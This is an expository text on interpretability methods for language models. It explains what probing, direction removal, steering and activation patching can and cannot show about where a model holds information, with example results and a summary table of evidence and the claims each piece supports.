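Removing one direction can be enough to stop linear probes from recovering a yes/no label, if it is the right direction. When Lee and colleagues removed the difference between the class means, newly trained probes fell to chance accuracy. In Jiang's example, that difference points along (1, 1), and removing it deletes both copies of the label. Later layers might still recover the label non-linearly, or from token positions the researcher left unchanged.

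If removing a probe's direction has no effect, researchers therefore need to refit the probe before they can conclude that the model doesn't use the information. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) found that removing such directions from a puzzle-solving network did no more harm than removing random ones. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), probes could read nesting depth early in the network, but removing the subspace they used had almost no effect. The paper's positive result is stronger, because blocking a single attention connection that carried the identity of the most recent unclosed bracket made the model fail.

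The layer where a probe works best may not be the one where an intervention has the largest effect. In Pythia-160M, which Jiang fine-tuned on the bracket task, probes were most accurate at layer 11 (98.8%). Removing the probe's direction hurt performance most at layer 7, where it caused a drop of 30 percentage points, although this varied widely between training runs. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), an ordinary probe worked equally well at every layer of Chameleon-7B, while an intervention had by far its largest effect at layer 5.

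### Adding a direction

Steering adds a multiple of the probe's direction to the activation to test whether the model's behaviour changes. A change shows that the direction can influence the output, but not that the model normally relies on it, because the added vector can be much larger than any natural variation.

Suppose the model's answer margins range from −2 to 2, and moving one unit along ŵ changes the margin by 0.1. If ordinary prompts differ by about 5 units along ŵ, that difference changes the margin by only about 0.5, so the model's answers depend mostly on other things. But adding 30 units raises every margin by 3, which turns every answer into a yes.

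Xiros and colleagues used steering to make models more willing to say that a problem couldn't be solved. They set the steering strength as a multiple of the average length of the whole activation, and even a small fraction of that length can move the activation further along one direction than it usually varies. Their result shows that steering can improve the models' behaviour, but it doesn't show that the models normally use these directions to decide whether to answer.

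### Patching activations between runs

Patching replaces an activation in one run with the activation from another run. Unlike steering, it uses a vector the model itself produced. If patching changes the answer, something in the new activation was enough to change it, given the rest of the run.

The interpretation of a patching result depends on the patch's location. If a researcher patches the last position after the final layer, the model must give the other run's answer, because nothing else affects the next token. Jiang patched the second-to-last layer of a 24-layer model and restored 97–98% of the difference between the two runs' logits, but this was close to guaranteed because only one layer was left to run.

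The November 2026 study of chain-of-thought activations used patching to create the probe's labels. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B questions from 25 tasks, once asking for step-by-step reasoning and once asking for the answer alone. They took the activation at each token of the reasoning and inserted it at the last token of the direct-answer prompt, with two layers left to run. If the model then answered correctly, they labelled the patch a success. They trained the probe to predict success from the inserted activation and tested it on questions absent from its training data.

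| Task | Llama: patches that worked | Llama: probe AUROC | Qwen: patches that worked | Qwen: probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric shapes | 4% | 0.91 | 14% | 0.93 |
| Web of lies (who is telling the truth) | 13% | 0.92 | 31% | 0.79 |
| GSM8K word problems | 26% | 0.77 | 30% | 0.80 |
| Boolean expressions | 47% | 0.71 | 56% | 0.73 |
| Causal judgement | 20% | 0.80 | 45% | 0.52 |
| **Mean of 25 tasks** | 17% | 0.84 | 28% | 0.80 |

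AUROC here measures how well the probes predict which patches will work, not how often patches work. On geometric shapes, patches rarely worked, but the probes predicted very well which ones would. Across tasks, AUROC and the patch success rate had almost no correlation for Llama (−0.12). For Qwen the correlation was −0.57, mainly because its probes were weaker on tasks with two possible answers. On those tasks a patch can succeed by luck about half the time, which probably makes the labels noisier.

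A successful patch also doesn't prove that the activation contained the answer, because the patch may have changed how the model responded. In a related experiment in the same study, changing the activation made the models write out short calculations on arithmetic problems, despite an instruction in the prompt not to show any steps.

In that experiment, the researchers averaged the successful and the failed activations for each question, then turned the direct prompt's activation towards the successful average and away from the failed one. Accuracy rose from 46% to 85% for Llama and from 52% to 86% for Qwen. But the researchers sorted the activations using the correct answers, so each question's direction depended partly on its own answer. The result therefore can't show that the models already contained these answers.

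Using one average direction for each task removed the benefit, with accuracies of 46% and 50%. Yet the probes, which also had one direction per task, worked well on new questions. Successful activations evidently have something in common that a probe can detect, but adding this common part to a prompt isn't enough to produce the right answer. The part that produces the right answer seems specific to each question.

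### Which claims about location the evidence supports

| Evidence | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| A probe succeeds at one layer and token position | A linear classifier can read the label there. It may also be readable elsewhere. |
| A probe fails there | This kind of probe, with this much training data, can't read the label there. |
| Accuracy rises between two layers | The layers in between brought the information to this position or made it easier to read. |
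| Accuracy falls towards the last layer | The label became harder to read linearly. The model may already have used it. |
| The tuned lens gives the model's final answer at an early layer | The model's prediction has largely formed by then, whether it is right or wrong. |
| Removing one direction changes the answer | The model is sensitive to that direction at that layer. |
| Removing one direction has no effect | Nothing about use, unless a refitted probe also fails. |
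| Removing all linearly readable information does far more harm than removing a random subspace of the same size | The model needs something in the removed subspace. |
| Adding a direction changes the answer | The direction can influence the output. |
| Patching an activation changes the answer | The inserted activation contains enough to change the answer in that run. |
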